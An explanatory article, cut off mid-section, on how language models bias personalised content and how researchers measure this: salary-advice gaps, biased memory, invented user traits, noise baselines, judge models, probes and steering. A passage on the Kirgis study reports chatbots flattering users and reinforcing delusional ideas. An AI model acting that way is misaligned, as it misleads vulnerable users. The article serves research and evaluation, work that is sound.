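# Bias in Content That Language Models Tailor to a User, Including Bias the User Never Expressed

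## Three ways a bias can enter content made for one user

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They produce tailored content, which means they adjust advice, examples and wording to what the conversation or a stored profile suggests about the user. People want much of this content, such as slower explanations for beginners and recipes without meat for vegetarians. But it can also be biased against the user or someone else, even when the user has said nothing prejudiced.

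A marketing manager with a job offer might ask a chatbot which terms to negotiate. Bias could enter the answer in three ways.

The model may apply its own stereotypes about the group it takes the user to belong to. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested for this in advice on job negotiations. In the larger of their two studies, they sent 80,000 queries to four models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns and holding qualifications and occupation constant. All four models recommended lower salary targets for women, with gaps from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also ranked 25 negotiable terms, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women and stock options and relocation help higher for men. The prompts didn't mention children, family or preferences, so the models had inferred the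 user's goals from the name and pronouns.

Bias can also come from the user. Suppose the manager has complained to the chatbot for months that older colleagues slowed down every project. He has never said that older people are less able, and he might deny thinking so. If the chatbot stores those complaints, it could advise him to hold out for a young, fast-moving team, and so repeat a prejudice that he holds but has not declared. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*. They had one model rewrite ordinary exam questions so that each was still solvable but included a story that blamed a setback on some group or showed patronising concern for it. A second model answered the questions, saved the exchanges and later retrieved them as normal background. Its judgements of people grew more biased over 100 turns.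 No real users took part, so the study shows that bias can enter this way but not how often real users' prejudices do.

Finally, the chatbot may give the manager views or traits that he does not have. It might tell him to ask for less travel because of his children when he has none. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked for personal content such as a dating profile, a birthday gift or a description of the user's apartment. A judge model (a language model that rates other models' answers) then sorted every claim about the user into one of four classes:

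- grounded, if it restated what the user had said;
- reasonable, if it went one common-sense step further;
- stereotype, if it put a group's supposed traits in place of evidence about the person;
- fabricated, if it had no basis at all.

On average, 31.1% of claims were fabrications and 10.5% were stereotypes, for a total of 41.6%. I would not read that total as the share of false statements in everyday use. The judge counted any unsupported claim, even one that happened to fit the fictional user, and a model asked to describe someone's apartment from three facts can hardly avoid inventing details.

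One of these failures can lead to another. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a man who tells a model his gender and then talks about clothing design, after which the model identifies him as a woman. A stereotype about hobbies caused the model to get his gender wrong, and that error could then lead to stereotyped advice.

### Why one test and one remedy will not do

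Researchers usually test a model for stereotypes by sending the same request twice, changing only the cue to the user's identity, and comparing the answers. This counterfactual test works poorly for traits the model invents. If a model gives every software engineer a minimalist apartment, the male and female versions of the request get the same apartment, and the comparison shows no difference. Catching the invention requires checking each claim against what the user disclosed. But that check would miss a low salary target, because the target asserts nothing about the user.

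An undeclared prejudice is harder to establish, because the researcher needs evidence of what the user thinks. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that a record of behaviour is enough. In its simulations, standard classifiers and even the best possible decision rule did no better than chance (0.500 ± 0.003) at detecting whether an agent was biased from its actions alone, because the agent's surroundings could explain the same actions. An observer who also saw the payoffs could learn something about the agent's bias. Real conversations contain words as well as choices, so they may reveal more than this idealised setting, but the result is a good reason to test users actively instead of only reading their logs.

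The remedies also differ. Accurate information about the user corrects an invented trait but can leave a stereotype untouched. For example, a model that correctly identifies the manager as a woman may still suggest the lower salary. Adding more detail does not reliably help. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that Llama and Gemma models kept suggesting social-policy degrees to women and transgender users even when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background. A developer can try to change the model's associations directly, but that will not delete the manager's complaints about older colleagues from storage. To address bias in stored conversations, Ma and colleagues attached a fairness tag to each exchange before the system saved it.

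### What a chatbot has to go on

An identity cue is anything that hints at a user's group without stating it, such as a name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by its maker, OpenAI, lists several places where a name can appear. It may be in the request itself, as when someone pastes in a résumé, or in an earlier turn of the same conversation. ChatGPT's memory, which keeps notes for later conversations, may have stored it, and the most common single note was the user's name. Users can also give it in custom instructions, a standing profile that describes them or how they want the chatbot to respond. Some services ask for a first name at the start. In 2024 ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats.

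Names are only one kind of cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) also tested dialect, past dialogue and explicit statements of identity, and found that cues to the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. Future systems may have access to many more cues, such as the email archives, browsing history and calendars mentioned in *Tailored to you* (2026).

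A cue affects the content only if the model links it to something else, and those links come first from the training text. If women's names appear near words about family more often than men's names do, the model learns that pattern. Developers cannot simply strip such patterns out because, as *AI biases as asymmetries* points out, language models only work because some words appear together more often than others.

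Most developers then train the model further on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answer people prefer more likely. This helps reduce bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without this later training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with it did. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes to be roughly 3 to 12 times less common after the later training than before it. In one of their examples, an early version of GPT-4o-mini, asked "What is 44:4", brought up infants for a user named Melissa and chromosomes for one named Anthony. The finished model answered 11 to both. Eloundou and colleagues note that one pair of answers proves little, since a chatbot's answers vary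 from run to run.

### Implicit personalisation

Implicit personalisation means tailoring an answer to traits that the model has inferred from cues and the user has not stated. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in this sense, as *IP-Dialog* (2025) acknowledges. *User Persona Identification and New Service Adaptation Recommendation* (2023) had already used the term to mean building a profile from a user's past actions.

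Jin and colleagues use the example of a user who asks, "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American, so the answer is brown. A user who writes "colour" is probably British, so the answer is black and white. They define this process as the model inferring a user's background from the way they ask, then fitting the response to that background. The definition covers both good and bad results, and they propose a separate set of moral questions for evaluating them.

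In the first of their three case studies, all seven models they tested gave different answers to American and British spellings, which is mostly welcome. In the second, they asked for essays in African-American English or in the English of second-language speakers, and only Alpaca's essays differed significantly in quality. In the third, more troubling case, a user professed a true or false belief and then asked a factual question. A false belief, such as that the earth is flat, lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the next question by about 7 percentage points. The model may have inferred that the user held other false beliefs, or the false sentence may have disrupted its answer; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

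Personalisation can also use only what the user has supplied. The experiments in *Tailored to you* did this, and instructed the model not to speculate about the person. Bias can occur even when the model doesn't have to guess the user's identity. In the smaller study by Born and colleagues, users stated their gender, and men received salary recommendations $2,408 higher on average.

### Explicit and implicit bias

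Explicit bias is a prejudice that a person states or a model outputs when asked. Implicit bias shows in associations or choices without being stated. Both terms come from psychology, where implicit bias has a contested history.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes explicit bias in people as attitudes that someone consciously holds and can report, and implicit bias as automatic associations between social groups and other concepts. The best-known measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant words presumably associates flowers with pleasantness. The same method works for social groups, and people who report egalitarian views often show a bias on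 the test.

Researchers disagree about what "implicit" means here. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) say the word can describe either a measure that gets at an attitude indirectly or a mental process that runs automatically or unconsciously. They recommend the first meaning, partly because researchers can agree on whether a measure is indirect much more easily than on whether a process is automatic. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reports that people can predict their own results on the test rather well, which is evidence against equating implicit with unconscious. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* notes that "implicit bias" may refer to the association, the process that activates it, or the discriminatory behaviour that follows.

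Researchers applied the idea to language models when models began to pass direct tests of prejudice. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotype but didn't include enough information to answer. It correctly declined to choose on 98% of them. They then gave it a list of words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each. In a typical response, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

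More recent models show a similar gap. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found that current models largely suppress stereotypes when a label or name reveals a person's identity. But when the questions left the answer open and only hinted at identity through associated characteristics, all eight open-weight models (those anyone can download) showed more bias. A model that passes such a test with names may still give biased advice, since names alone changed the salary targets.

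Some of this literature, including Lin and Li's *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), describes the bias of models as unconscious. That wording goes beyond the evidence. The word-list test records which words the model writes, not reaction times or a hidden mental process. A model's implicit bias is a pattern of behaviour and does not imply an unconscious mind. Bai and colleagues say that they do not intend to anthropomorphise the systems or speculate about mechanisms. Apsel and Jones caution that a model that scores lower may be less biased, or may only do better on that particular task.

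The manager's prejudice about older colleagues is different because it belongs to a person. He may be unaware of it, or he may keep it to himself. The chatbot's stored notes could look the same in both cases.

### Bias against the user and bias against others

Low salary advice harms the user who asked for it, while other tailored text harms someone outside the conversation. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the user "first-person fairness", to distinguish it from fairness to people whom an AI system ranks or screens, such as loan applicants. Many ordinary requests involve fairness to both the user and someone else. In their example, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. The chatbot could treat Lakisha worse because of her name, and it could also describe Emily in stereotyped terms. Lin and Li reproduce two reference letters written by a model. The one for Kelly,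 a female student, praises her interpersonal skills and calls her a pleasure to work with, while the one for Joseph calls him a natural leader.

An undeclared prejudice will often affect a third party, because it is usually about people other than the user. If the manager asks for a reference for an older colleague, the earlier complaints could influence the letter, which the colleague may never see. A counterfactual test that changes only the manager's name would not detect this, because the colleague's age stays the same in both versions.

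## How bias in tailored answers is measured

### The counterfactual test

For the marketing manager with the job offer, a counterfactual test could go like this:

1. The researchers fix the request word for word, including the manager's experience, city and prospective employer.
2. They change one cue. In one version a stored note gives the user's name as Todd, and in the other as Claire.
3. They collect several answers to each version, because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice.
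4. They score every answer, for instance from 0 to 10 for how ambitious its advice is.
5. They compare Todd's scores with Claire's.

The test only works for requests where the user's group should make no difference. Otherwise, a gap in the scores may reflect good tailoring. Tonneau and colleagues used health questions for which the right advice didn't depend on race or gender, and salary questions that gave the job, location, education and experience. They also told the models to reply with only yes, no or a number. This makes scoring exact, but it leaves out tone, emphasis and choice of examples, where bias can also appear. Eloundou and colleagues replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different stored names. Their test covers what people really ask, but the answers are much harder to score.

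Studies vary a lot in how many times they repeat each prompt. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, sampled three answers to each prompt. The experiment in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used 216 profiles of a start-up founder and repeated each 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model run. Repeats make an average more precise, but they don't correct a badly chosen cue. In the founder experiment, ChatGPT generated the names, and the researchers did not check whether people would infer the intended gender and origin from them.

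Measured bias can depend on how the model is asked for a score. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis plan in advance and tested applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two of 36 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Whether the model rated or ranked the applications affected the results about as much as the demographics did.

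### Why the test needs a noise baseline

Suppose Todd's and Claire's answers differ by 1.4 points on average. Before attributing this gap to the name, researchers should measure the noise baseline, which is how much two answers differ when nothing about the user has changed. If two of Claire's answers differ by 1.1 points on average, most of the gap would have appeared without changing the name, and answers to different names are only 0.3 points further apart than answers to the same name.

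Eloundou and colleagues correct their score for chance. One of their prompts asks for simple projects "for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name, then in a quarter of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman will get the childhood projects and the man the engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter they will get the reverse. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives zero, the correct score for a chatbot that ignores the name.

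Repeating a prompt with the same name measures only the randomness in a model's output. Wording also affects the output, and changing a name or pronoun always changes the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender, and a statistically indistinguishable 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The patients were people described in the questions, not users, but tests of user cues have the same problem.

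Yang and colleagues recommend a baseline of harmless rewordings that alter about as much text as the change of identity does, because larger rewordings can change more answers. On one triage question, a small Llama model changed about 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and about 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues also reran an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on models' triage decisions. Of 24 effects, 14 stood out from the models' own random variation, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the paraphrase baseline. In the main analysis, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance, all for a more expressive writing style and none for gender.

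Comparing the effect of changing gender words with the effect of paraphrasing could hide real bias if the paraphrase baseline is too high. To check for this, the researchers swapped the gender words and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time, far above the baseline. The null results still need some caution, because the triage data contained only 100 cases and a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too high. Even with a sound baseline, a null result leaves open the possibility of an effect no bigger than a paraphrase's.

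### Size and direction

The 1.4 and 1.1 points in the example show how far apart two answers are, but not which user got the better one. If Claire scores 1.4 points lower than Todd on half the requests and 1.4 points higher on the rest, the average distance is 1.4 and the average difference is zero. If she scores 1.4 points lower on every request, the average distance is still 1.4, but the average difference is now 1.4 points in Todd's favor. To find out which user is at a disadvantage, researchers have to keep the plus and minus signs when they average.

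Measuring which way a model's probabilities shift can reveal a bias that hardly shows in how often its answers change. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. This would cut a probability of 50% to about 38%. Qwen's probabilities were usually far enough from 50% that the shift didn't change the answer.

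The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports both the size and the direction of personalisation. To separate personalisation from noise, researchers sent each question through users' own accounts twice with memory on and twice with it off.

### Comparing several groups at once

Demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest rate at which groups receive or make a given choice:

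demographic parity difference = highest group rate − lowest group rate

If a chatbot advises 15 of 20 men but only 6 of 20 women to ask for more money, the rates are 0.75 and 0.30, and the difference is 0.45.

The gap between the highest and lowest group rates is biased upwards in small samples, because it can't be negative and the two groups are picked for having the most extreme results. Suppose a chatbot gives every user the advice with 50% probability. The true gap is zero, but the expected measured gap is about 0.28 with six groups of 20 users, 0.13 with two groups of 20, and 0.09 with six groups of 200. A gap of 0.45 between two groups of 20 is strong evidence of a real difference, because chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. With six groups of 20, chance would produce a largest gap of at least 0.45 about 7% of the time.

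In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) use simulation to check whether a gap between groups could be due to chance. They generate many sets of results in which every group has the same true rate, and count an observed gap as significant only if it exceeds 95% of the simulated gaps.

Ma and colleagues, who studied bias in stored conversations, needed a measure for scores instead of yes-or-no choices. They used generalised bias variance (GBV), which despite its name is the standard deviation of the groups' mean scores:

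GBV = √[((m₁ − m)² + … + (m_K − m)²) / K]

Here m₁ to m_K are the mean scores of the K groups, and m is the average of those means. If three groups have means of 70, 64 and 61, then m is 65 and the deviations from it are 5, −1 and −4. The squares of these deviations add up to 42, so their average is 14, and the square root of that is about 3.7.

The formula works without deciding in advance which group is privileged, which helps when comparing, say, four religions. But the result doesn't show which groups are favoured. If the first and third groups swap scores, it is still 3.7. When a fairness instruction led models to overcompensate for marginalised groups, the overcompensation also raised the measure.

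Noise inflates this measure too. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) calculates the inflation for the ordinary sample variance, which divides by K − 1 and has no square root. On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the group results. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the inflation. Researchers who then resample their data to get a margin of error must correct twice, because resampling adds more chance error. In simulations with no true gap, 95% intervals with a single correction never contained the true value, while those with the double correction contained it more than 99% of the time.

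### Judge models

Stories and cover letters, unlike salary figures, need interpretation. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers leave much of this scoring to judge models, which also make errors.

Eloundou and colleagues first told their judge which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man. It labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often contradicted itself by doing so again when they swapped the genders. To fix this, they removed the genders and had the judge choose whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. Since the order of the answers could also affect the verdict, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

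The researchers then compared the judge's ratings with people's. For gender, crowd workers rated 50 pairs of answers, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. For race the correlations were lower: 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons, 0.67 for Black–White and 0.34 for Hispanic–White. The study's gender results are therefore more trustworthy than its race results. Another judge, a large Llama model, reached 0.69 on the Hispanic–White pairs, but none of the seven judges tested was best on all four comparisons.

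People also disagree with each other. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded chatbot conversations. Their overall scores correlated at only 0.52, and each assistant's scores agreed more with the judge model's than with the other assistant's. A judge model can thus match the general view of a text fairly well, at least for some kinds of bias, but predicting how one user will react to an answer written for them is harder. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judge models predicted whether users liked parts of personalised research reports, and none did better than always guessing the more common verdict.

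### Developer interfaces and real accounts

Most of these tests use a program that sends requests to the model through a developer interface (API). Ordinary users reach the model through an app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and memory.

Kirgis and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with the developer versions of the same models. They had one model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into the website by hand, and a program sent such messages to the developer versions. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and interface. The research assistants graded every reply for negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for positive behaviour, such as pushing back.

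ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the developer interface as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to developer-interface results. The results also changed over time. In August 2025 the developer version of ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October the pattern had reversed.

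The study examined delusion and sycophancy, not group bias, and included only 14 conversations per condition. The researchers used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they could not test the influence of memory.

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) included user history by asking 800 people to paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. They compared the answers with those from the developer interface. When asked to recommend companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of developer-interface answers but 35% of those from real accounts. More variety is not in itself bias, since different users may want different companies, but a test without user history could miss any bias that personalisation adds. Invented user profiles tended to produce even more variety than real accounts did. They could be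 a cheap substitute for real accounts if researchers first calibrate them against real use.

### What a test with one cue misses

A name usually carries more information than the trait under study. For example, it can mix ancestry with class, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models identified the intended race from every name, but one also classified 93% of the Black-coded names as lower-status. Another classified none of them as lower-status, and no model classified a White-coded name that way. A difference in answers between Black-coded and White-coded names could therefore come from race, class or both. To separate the two, researchers would need names that differ in race but not in perceived status.

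Names also hint at age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models more often chose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race.

The measured bias can reverse direction when a different cue is used to signal the same group. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and task, and in eight of them at least two cues gave racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. The result from a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers recommend testing several cues and reporting each result separately.

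Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models. The models' average answers were strongly correlated across cues, but the differences between groups changed with the cue. Two groups' results are often nearly equal, so a slight change in either can reverse the gap between them. Bias was also stronger when the prompt stated the user's group outright. People rarely do this when they use a chatbot, so tests with explicit labels may overstate everyday bias.

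Finding no gap is also ambiguous, because the model may have inferred the user's group and ignored it, or never inferred it. Researchers can check this with probes, which are tools that read inferred traits from a model's internal activity. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a name test can't detect bias that arises from what different groups write about or how they write, because the request stays fixed.

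Some effects are too small for any one user to notice but still matter in aggregate. If a chatbot gives a worse answer because of the user's name once in 1,000 requests, it will give 100,000 worse answers over 100 million requests. Researchers need large tests to detect small effects. For example, if women get the simpler of two explanations 53% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, it takes about 2,200 pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

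## How a model guesses who the user is

Suppose the marketing manager asks a chatbot for help with a dress he is sewing. He doesn't mention his gender, and the chatbot has no form for recording it. The word "dress" can still affect later answers because of how a language model processes text.

The model splits the conversation into words and parts of words and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called an activation. It revises these lists in a series of steps, called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, has 32 layers, and each of its lists contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds information from earlier in the conversation to later lists, so the list at the end of the latest request reflects everything before it. The model uses that last list to calculate which word is likely to come next.

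A cue in a message changes the numbers the model computes internally. If sewing and women's names often occur together in the training text, a message about sewing may shift these numbers in much the same direction as "I'm a woman" would. The internal user representation is the pattern in them that encodes what the model has inferred about the user. Researchers can't read this pattern by eye, so they use tools such as linear probes and surprisal scores.

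### Probes and surprisal

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts a group. For each group g, it learns one weight for every number in the activation h, and then computes a score:

score for group g = w_g · h + b_g

The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding the results. The term b_g is a constant. The probe predicts the group with the highest score. If an activation had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the weights were (1, −1) for women and (−1, 2) for men, the scores without constants would be 1 for women and 0 for men, so the probe would predict that the user is a woman.

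Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on short introductions that either stated an identity ("Hi, I'm a girl") or did not ("Hi"). After each one they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the model's activation at that point. The probes classified each introduction as one of the groups or as "no information", with perfect accuracy from about the middle layers onwards.

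Surprisal needs no trained classifier. Researchers add the same unfinished sentence and check how likely the model thinks each ending is:

surprisal = −log(probability)

A likely word has a low surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. The group with the lowest surprisal counts as the model's leading guess.

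Ranking groups by surprisal always puts one first, even when the model has no evidence about the user. When simulated users gave no identity and discussed only neutral topics, "white" had the lowest surprisal (the highest probability) in 99.6% of Llama's conversations and "black" in 98.0% of Gemma's. These figures may reflect how common each phrase is in the training text rather than a guess about the user. Changes in the ranking when the topics change are more informative.

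### When the topic contradicts the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues used both tools to test whether models retain what users state about themselves. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, each with an introduction and six further messages. The simulated users belonged to 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. In the six messages, they asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread, and others used items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men. Most of the 404 stereotyped items came from social science articles. Three open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, wrote the replies.

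When users did not state their identity, stereotyped topics often changed how the probes classified them. The probe for Gemma classified users as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%, and for OLMo it stayed at zero.

When the researchers asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from their culture, revealed more. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, Llama mentioned a Hispanic identity in 34.3% of its answers to indirect questions, compared with none after neutral topics. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a decoder trained to read a model's activations revealed more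 of what the model had inferred about the user than direct questions did.

In the hardest test, users stated one identity and then talked about topics associated with another. The table gives some of the probe results after the sixth message. The last two columns come from the same conversations, so they show how often the probe predicted each group when the stated identity and the topics conflicted.

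| Model | Stated identity | Topics associated with | Stated identity predicted, neutral topics | Stated identity predicted, conflicting topics | Stereotyped group predicted, conflicting topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic people | 99.7% | 23.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemma | White | Asian people | 100% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Men | 84.6% | 27.4% | 56.4% |
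| Gemma | Male | Women | 99.8% | 55.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemma | Asian | White people | 99.8% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama | Female | Men | 91.2% | 55.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama | Black | Hispanic people | 100% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| OLMo | Male | Women | 81.2% | 42.2% | 0.0% |

Stereotypes affected Gemma the most. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe generally favoured the stereotyped group, at 56.4% to 74.2%, over the stated one, at 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama mostly kept the stated race but was less reliable on gender. Gemma kept stated ages more reliably than stated race or gender, and topics associated with white people hardly changed its inferences about any user.

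When Gemma follows a stereotype instead of the identity the user stated, the topics of the later messages make the difference. Distance from the introduction is not enough to explain it, because the probe still identified every white user after six neutral messages. The user states an identity once and then gives six cues that suggest a different one, and learning to predict the next word doesn't teach a model that the statement should override the cues. In OLMo, the stated identity seems to fade without the stereotype replacing it. Its probe accuracy for gender fell to 44.1% even with neutral topics, and stereotypically female topics never led the probe to classify a man as a woman.

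The probe could also be detecting the topic of the conversation. It was trained on one-line introductions, and six messages about Asian food and hobbies might move the activations towards "Asian" regardless of what the model has inferred about the person. The age results are a reason for caution, because the probe classified every user of Gemma as a child when the topics were neutral and no age was stated.

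A large shift in the probe readings can come with only a small change in Gemma's answers to the indirect questions. When a user's stated gender conflicted with the one stereotypically linked to the topics, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% of answers. For race, the figure was at most 7.4%, even though the probe readings had shifted by up to 74 percentage points. These figures count only explicit mentions, so they would miss a story that put the user at a lunar new year festival without naming their race.

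### Steering with the probe's weights

A probe can show that the activations contain information about the user, but not that the model uses this information to write its answer. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the text changes too.

Neplenbroek and colleagues did this by steering. They took the probe's weights for a chosen group, multiplied them by a number N and added the result to the activations at ten of the later layers:

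h′ = h + N × w_g

They set N to 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about 100 times smaller than Llama's.

Steering towards the stated identity largely worked. When non-binary users discussed stereotypically male topics with Gemma, the share of conversations in which "non-binary" had the lowest surprisal rose from 0% to 98.4%. The weakest result among Gemma's race and gender conflicts was for Hispanic users with stereotypically Black interests, for whom the corresponding share rose from 14.0% to 68.8%. Steering also changed the text. For men who discussed stereotypically female topics, the share of indirect answers that mentioned a male user rose from 46.4% to 81.4%. When N was too large, however, the writing deteriorated, and one story ended by repeating a phrase about a "son" over and over.

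Even when this remedy works, it also makes the model mention the user's group more often. The manager might prefer sewing advice that doesn't bring up his gender.

Steering towards "no information" was meant for users who had never stated an identity, and it mostly failed. Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender somewhat less often, but Llama's mentions of a Hispanic identity rose from 34.3% to 42.0%, and OLMo's mentions of a Black identity rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. This is probably because the probe learned "no information" from plain greetings, and adding the pattern of a greeting does not remove the pattern the topics already produced.

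A direction that is good for reading a trait may also be poor for changing it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked models multiple-choice questions about the user and tried to flip the answers by steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the difference between two groups' average activations flipped 21% of answers, while a random direction flipped 13%. The researchers then trained a compact version of the user representation to write back into the model, and steering with it flipped 78%. But on average it also flipped 37% of the answers about traits they were not trying to change.

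Steering shows that adding a direction can change a model's answers, but researchers need to remove the direction to find out whether an ordinary answer depends on it.

### From a cue to a list of films

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) traced the effect of cues from a model's activations to its finished answer. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched sets of dialogues for each of nine groups. One version of a dialogue contained cues to the group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or playground games, and the other had neutral details in the same places. Neither version named the group, and both ended with the same request for five films.

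The researchers compared the films' plot summaries to measure how much the themes had changed. They also had GPT-4o label each film to see whether more of the five were associated with the group. One of the researchers agreed with 93% of the labels for race and 83% for gender but only 63% for age, so the age results are less reliable.

For the internal change, they calculated an activation contrast, which is the activation after the cued dialogue minus the activation after the neutral one:

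ΔA = A(cued dialogue, request) − A(neutral dialogue, request)

They then divided its length by the length of the activation for the request alone, so that they could compare layers with larger and smaller numbers:

s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(request)‖

For example, if the two activations were (3, 5) and (0, 1), the contrast would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the request alone had an activation of length 10, s would be 0.5.

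Yan and colleagues chose the layers by running the neutral dialogue and replacing its activation at one layer with the one from the cued dialogue. They ranked the layers by how close this moved the model's next-word prediction to the cued prediction, then averaged s over the top ten.

Black cues and child cues changed the recommendations of all five models. In these two conditions, the films tended to change more in dialogues with a larger contrast. The correlations for Black cues ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 for themes and from 0.72 to 0.85 for labels. The highest correlation in the study, 0.87, was for Asian cues and themes in Llama, so the size of the contrast accounted for about three quarters of the variation between dialogues. Where cues barely changed the films, the correlations were usually weak.

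White cues had no significant effect on any model, but this doesn't show that the models treat white users neutrally. If a model already recommends films as though the user were white, a white cue would change little. Holmov and colleagues found some evidence of such a default when they decoded the average user representation in three models. The default user was male, European and middle-income, although the models' confidence in these traits was low and the default partly reflected the conversations the researchers used. The labels may also have contributed to the null result, because the white label covered only a narrow range of films, such as Westerns and stories of small-town America.

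### When two cues combine

Real users give more than one cue about who they are. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote dialogues with two cues for each of two traits, such as race and gender, and compared them with dialogues that contained the two cues for only one trait.

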